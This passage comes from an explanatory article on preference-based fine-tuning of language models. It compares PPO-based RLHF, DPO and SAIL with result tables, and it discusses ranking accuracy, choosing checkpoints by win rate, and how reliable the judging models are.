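| HH | Oracle | Identity | 65.34 | 66.42 | 68.39 | 45.14 |
| HH | Oracle | Log-odds | 41.99 | 55.13 | 50.28 | 48.55 |
| HH | Reward model | Log-odds (RLHF) | 70.46 | 63.93 | 69.44 | 54.60 |
| HH | Reward model | Logarithm | 35.41 | 33.80 | 41.76 | 49.49 |
| OpenAssistant | Oracle | Identity | 52.13 | 66.69 | 66.21 | 52.31 |
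| OpenAssistant | Oracle | Log-odds | 49.55 | 44.34 | 53.66 | 46.15 |
| OpenAssistant | Reward model | Log-odds (RLHF) | 62.05 | 63.95 | 66.72 | 58.45 |

The rows with the oracle and the identity are the cleanest test, because training uses the same preferences and the same h as the final evaluation. In theory, lowering β can't reduce the optimum's win rate. If the better response always won and ties were negligible, the optimum would win 58% of comparisons at β = 1, 90% at β = 0.1 and over 99% at the two smallest values. The oracle's preferences are less clear-cut, but the win rate should still rise as β falls. On HH, the observed win rate instead fell slightly as β dropped below 0.1, and on OpenAssistant it fell from 66.69% to 52.13% at the smallest β.

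The 45.14% win rate at β = 1 is the clearest evidence that the optimiser failed. The untrained model scores exactly 0.5 on this objective. The trained policy's win rate is below 0.5 and the penalty can't raise its score, so on the test prompts it did worse than the untrained model on the objective it was trained to raise.

Across both datasets, 19 of the 72 trained policies lost more than half their comparisons with the starting model. The average win rate across all settings was 53.6% with the oracle's preferences, 57.6% with the reward model and 58.0% with the learned preference model, so perfect information about preferences brought no visible benefit.

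### Training loss and win rate

Zhang and Ranganath tested which features of a training run predicted its win rate. Training loss was a significant predictor (p = 0.0000827 in a rank correlation test). The source of preferences (p = 0.968) and β (p = 0.133) were not, and no pairwise comparison between choices of h showed a significant difference in win rate (p = 0.54, 0.87 and 0.87).

A small p-value can come from a modest correlation. If the test covered all 72 settings, this p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45 in size, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The test for β can easily miss a pattern like the one in these runs, because a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. The average win rate was 56.5% at β = 0.001, 56.2% at 0.01, 59.8% at 0.1 and 53.1% at 1.

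PPO's policy loss compares an updated policy with the one that generated the current batch of responses, so it only roughly tracks the penalised win rate. Zhang and Ranganath kept the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest policy loss from each run. Some of the disappointing win rates may therefore come from keeping the wrong checkpoint.

### Why a good objective can be hard to optimise

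Reinforcement learning has to discover good responses by sampling them. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each response, as in the earlier DPO example. Raising the score of a then changes the ordinary win rate at a rate of

π(a) · [ C(a) − W(π) ],

where C is again the calibrated reward. For the reference in the three-response example, this is 0.1 × (0.872 − 0.5), or 0.037. If the reference gave a only one time in a million, the rate would be about 0.0000004, and a run that sampled 100,000 responses would have a 90% chance of never seeing a at all. The best policy would still be the one that always answers a, but training would have almost no signal leading to it. Fine-tuning and DPO avoid this search, because their data already contain the responses to learn from.

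The signal is noisy as well. PPO estimates the gradient by multiplying each sampled response's score by the gradient of its log-probability. Subtracting the anchor's mean reward from every score has no effect on the average of this estimate. But if the program estimates that mean from a single random anchor response, the subtraction adds noise. RLHF drops the term, and Zhang and Ranganath compared runs with and without it:

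| Data | Anchor term | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Kept | 51.79 | 54.59 | 68.68 | 56.88 |
| HH | Dropped | 70.46 | 63.93 | 69.44 | 54.60 |
| OpenAssistant | Kept | 60.74 | 61.79 | 73.11 | 60.41 |
| OpenAssistant | Dropped | 62.05 | 63.95 | 66.72 | 58.45 |

Both versions rank all policies identically, but on HH their win rates differed by nearly 19 points at the smallest β. The noisier version also produced the best result in the table, 73.11%, so chance probably plays a large part. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running such training with several random seeds. They conclude that RLHF has the strongest theoretical guarantees, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning, but that the order reverses for ease of optimisation.

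Poor tuning might also explain the gap between theory and practice. The PPO runs on HH used a learning rate chosen from three values on OpenAssistant. On HH, 15 of 36 policies lost to the starting model, compared with 4 of 36 on OpenAssistant. A better learning rate might have narrowed the gap on HH.

Developers can check how much of a poor result is due to the optimiser. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a few thousand samples from the starting model to estimate, before any training, the highest expected reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-n reached or came close to this limit at every divergence tested. If a trained policy falls far below the limit, a better policy exists at the same divergence from the reference.

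### A convergence proof for online alignment

Some theorists instead look for objectives that an optimiser is certain to maximise. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an existing method called SAIL. In SAIL, the policy generates both responses in each pair, a judge labels them, and the policy takes a step to lower its DPO loss on them. They assume that each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant, and that training adjusts only the weights. Training only a network's last layer comes close to this.

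SAIL's objective is provably strongly concave near the starting point. It has a single peak there and curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so a policy with a small gradient must be close to the peak. The proof covers only weights within a distance of 0.174/β from the start, which is 1.74 for β = 0.1. Beyond that distance, the objective may no longer curve this way, and training could stall at a policy that isn't the best.

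Their remedy is a second penalty, γ · KL(ref ‖ π), which they call reverse KL, although it is forward KL in the terms used earlier. Under their assumptions, this penalty curves upward everywhere as a function of the weights, so subtracting it with a large enough γ gives the whole objective a single peak over any bounded set of weights. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the peak is roughly proportional to (1/ε) · log(1/ε). The printed formula for the minimum γ becomes negative when the set of weights is large enough, which conflicts with this argument and is probably a sign error. The penalty also moves the peak, so too large a γ makes the policy worse on the original objective.

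This solves a different problem from the one in the Pythia runs, where training failed to improve an objective that had the right guarantee. In this case training provably improves the objective, but the objective is a DPO loss, and a lower loss needn't mean a higher win rate. For example, when both responses come from the policy, the earlier policy (0.8000, 0.0110, 0.1890) still has a lower loss than (0.8000, 0.1996, 0.0004), 0.563 against 0.583, although it wins less often and is further from the reference.

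In experiments on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters won 22% of comparisons after DPO, 23% after SAIL and 34% after SAIL with the extra penalty. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 11%, 15% and 30%. But plain SAIL tied 60% of its Phi-3 comparisons, so counting ties as half a win cuts the penalty's advantage from 15 points to 5 (50% against 45%). Plain SAIL's average score on Phi-3 was slightly better than with the penalty.

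These runs trained small adapters throughout the network, a setup the theory doesn't cover. When Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama 3, the penalty raised the win rate from 5% to as much as 13%. The model still lost at least 58% of its comparisons at every γ they tried. Reliable convergence is therefore of limited use if the policy class contains no very good policy.

### Ranking accuracy

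Before the Pythia experiments, researchers had found that DPO's loss could improve with little change in which responses the model made more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models it tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored below 60% on common datasets.

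Even an optimal policy can rank a pair of responses wrongly if the reference policy does. Chen and colleagues therefore used the reference's probabilities and the share of people who preferred each response to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would achieve. For Zephyr, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β was 98% after adjusting for response length, while the actual accuracy was 54%. Across four models, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

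The loss permits this gap because it rewards improvement over the reference, even on pairs that stay in the wrong order. Let c be the amount by which the reference's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it falls to

log( 1 + e^(−βc) )

or below. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from its initial 0.693 to 0.554 if c = 3, and to 0.049 if c = 30. Long responses can easily differ by that much. When Chen and colleagues trained three models on HH, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly were in the right order by the time validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) reached its lowest point.

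They also tracked win rate during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on held-out data was still falling at that point, so stopping at its minimum would have missed the checkpoint with the highest win rate. The same pattern appeared when they varied the influence of the reference in the loss. The experiments used one dataset and measured distance in weights, which doesn't translate directly into KL divergence.

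### Later runs on larger models

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough later test of validation loss. It used DPO to train five Qwen3 models at many combinations of learning rate and β. The models ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the largest being five times the size of Pythia 2.8B. The paper scored the trained models on four chat tests judged by a language model and seven fixed tests of skills such as mathematics.

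Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss at each model size gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the fixed tests, where regret is 0 for the best run and 1 for the worst. At the smallest size, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat score. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between lower loss and better chat scores was only 0.18.

Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, so the same policy has a different loss at each β. But comparing only runs with the same β didn't reliably help, since the loss's correlation with the overall score then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. The loss did carry some information about chat quality in models above 0.6 billion parameters, where its average correlation with individual chat tests was positive at every size and reached 0.50 at 1.7 billion.

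In Mahadik and colleagues' runs at 4 billion parameters, the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO. The best run would beat the model before DPO in an estimated 73.3% of comparisons and the worst run in 84.5%. Settings that worked well for one dataset or model size often failed on another.

By comparison, the choice among direct losses may matter little once each is well tuned. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) plots win rate against KL divergence for several methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using each method's best learning rate and a range of β. On UltraFeedback, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped. This agrees with the Pythia finding that no choice of h was consistently best.

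Better optimisation may still bring gains. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) introduces DAR, which combines a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference with another that keeps the optimisation stable. On Qwen2.5-7B, DAR's average win rate against the reference over three tasks was 92.42%, compared with 85.15% for GRPO, the strongest alternative. Qwen3-32B supplied the training labels and GPT-5.1 judged the results, so the test was more demanding than the Pythia experiments, where one small model did both.

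### Choosing checkpoints by win rate

All this supports Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose DPO checkpoints by their win rate on held-out prompts. The advice extends to supervised fine-tuning, where *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that validation loss can also diverge from the quality of the text a model generates.

Measuring win rates takes more work than reading off a loss, but developers don't need to finish every run. Mahadik and colleagues found that scores after 20% to 30% of training helped predict which settings would end up best.

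When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate, that measurement will usually be too high, because a checkpoint is more likely to be picked if its error happens to be in its favour. On 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 8 points too high. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes some of the errors cancel, but the developer should still measure the chosen model again on fresh prompts.

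The reliability of win rate also depends on the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports online DPO runs for harmlessness in which the policy's win rate under a weak judge often exceeded 90% while its accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10%. Selecting by that win rate would have favoured the damaged models. A second judge not used in training offers some protection. In the Qwen3 runs, two judges from different developers ranked the settings almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but disagreed at 0.6 billion (−0.27). Judges that agree may still share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers, so tests of other skills remain necessary.

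A loss that tolerates overtraining would make the choice of checkpoint less critical. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces DPO's implicit reward β log w with β(log w)/w, where w is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The new reward peaks when w is about 2.7, so the loss does not favour raising a preferred response's probability beyond that point. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four passes over Reddit summaries and report that their method resisted overoptimisation better than DPO and performed competitively on standard tests.
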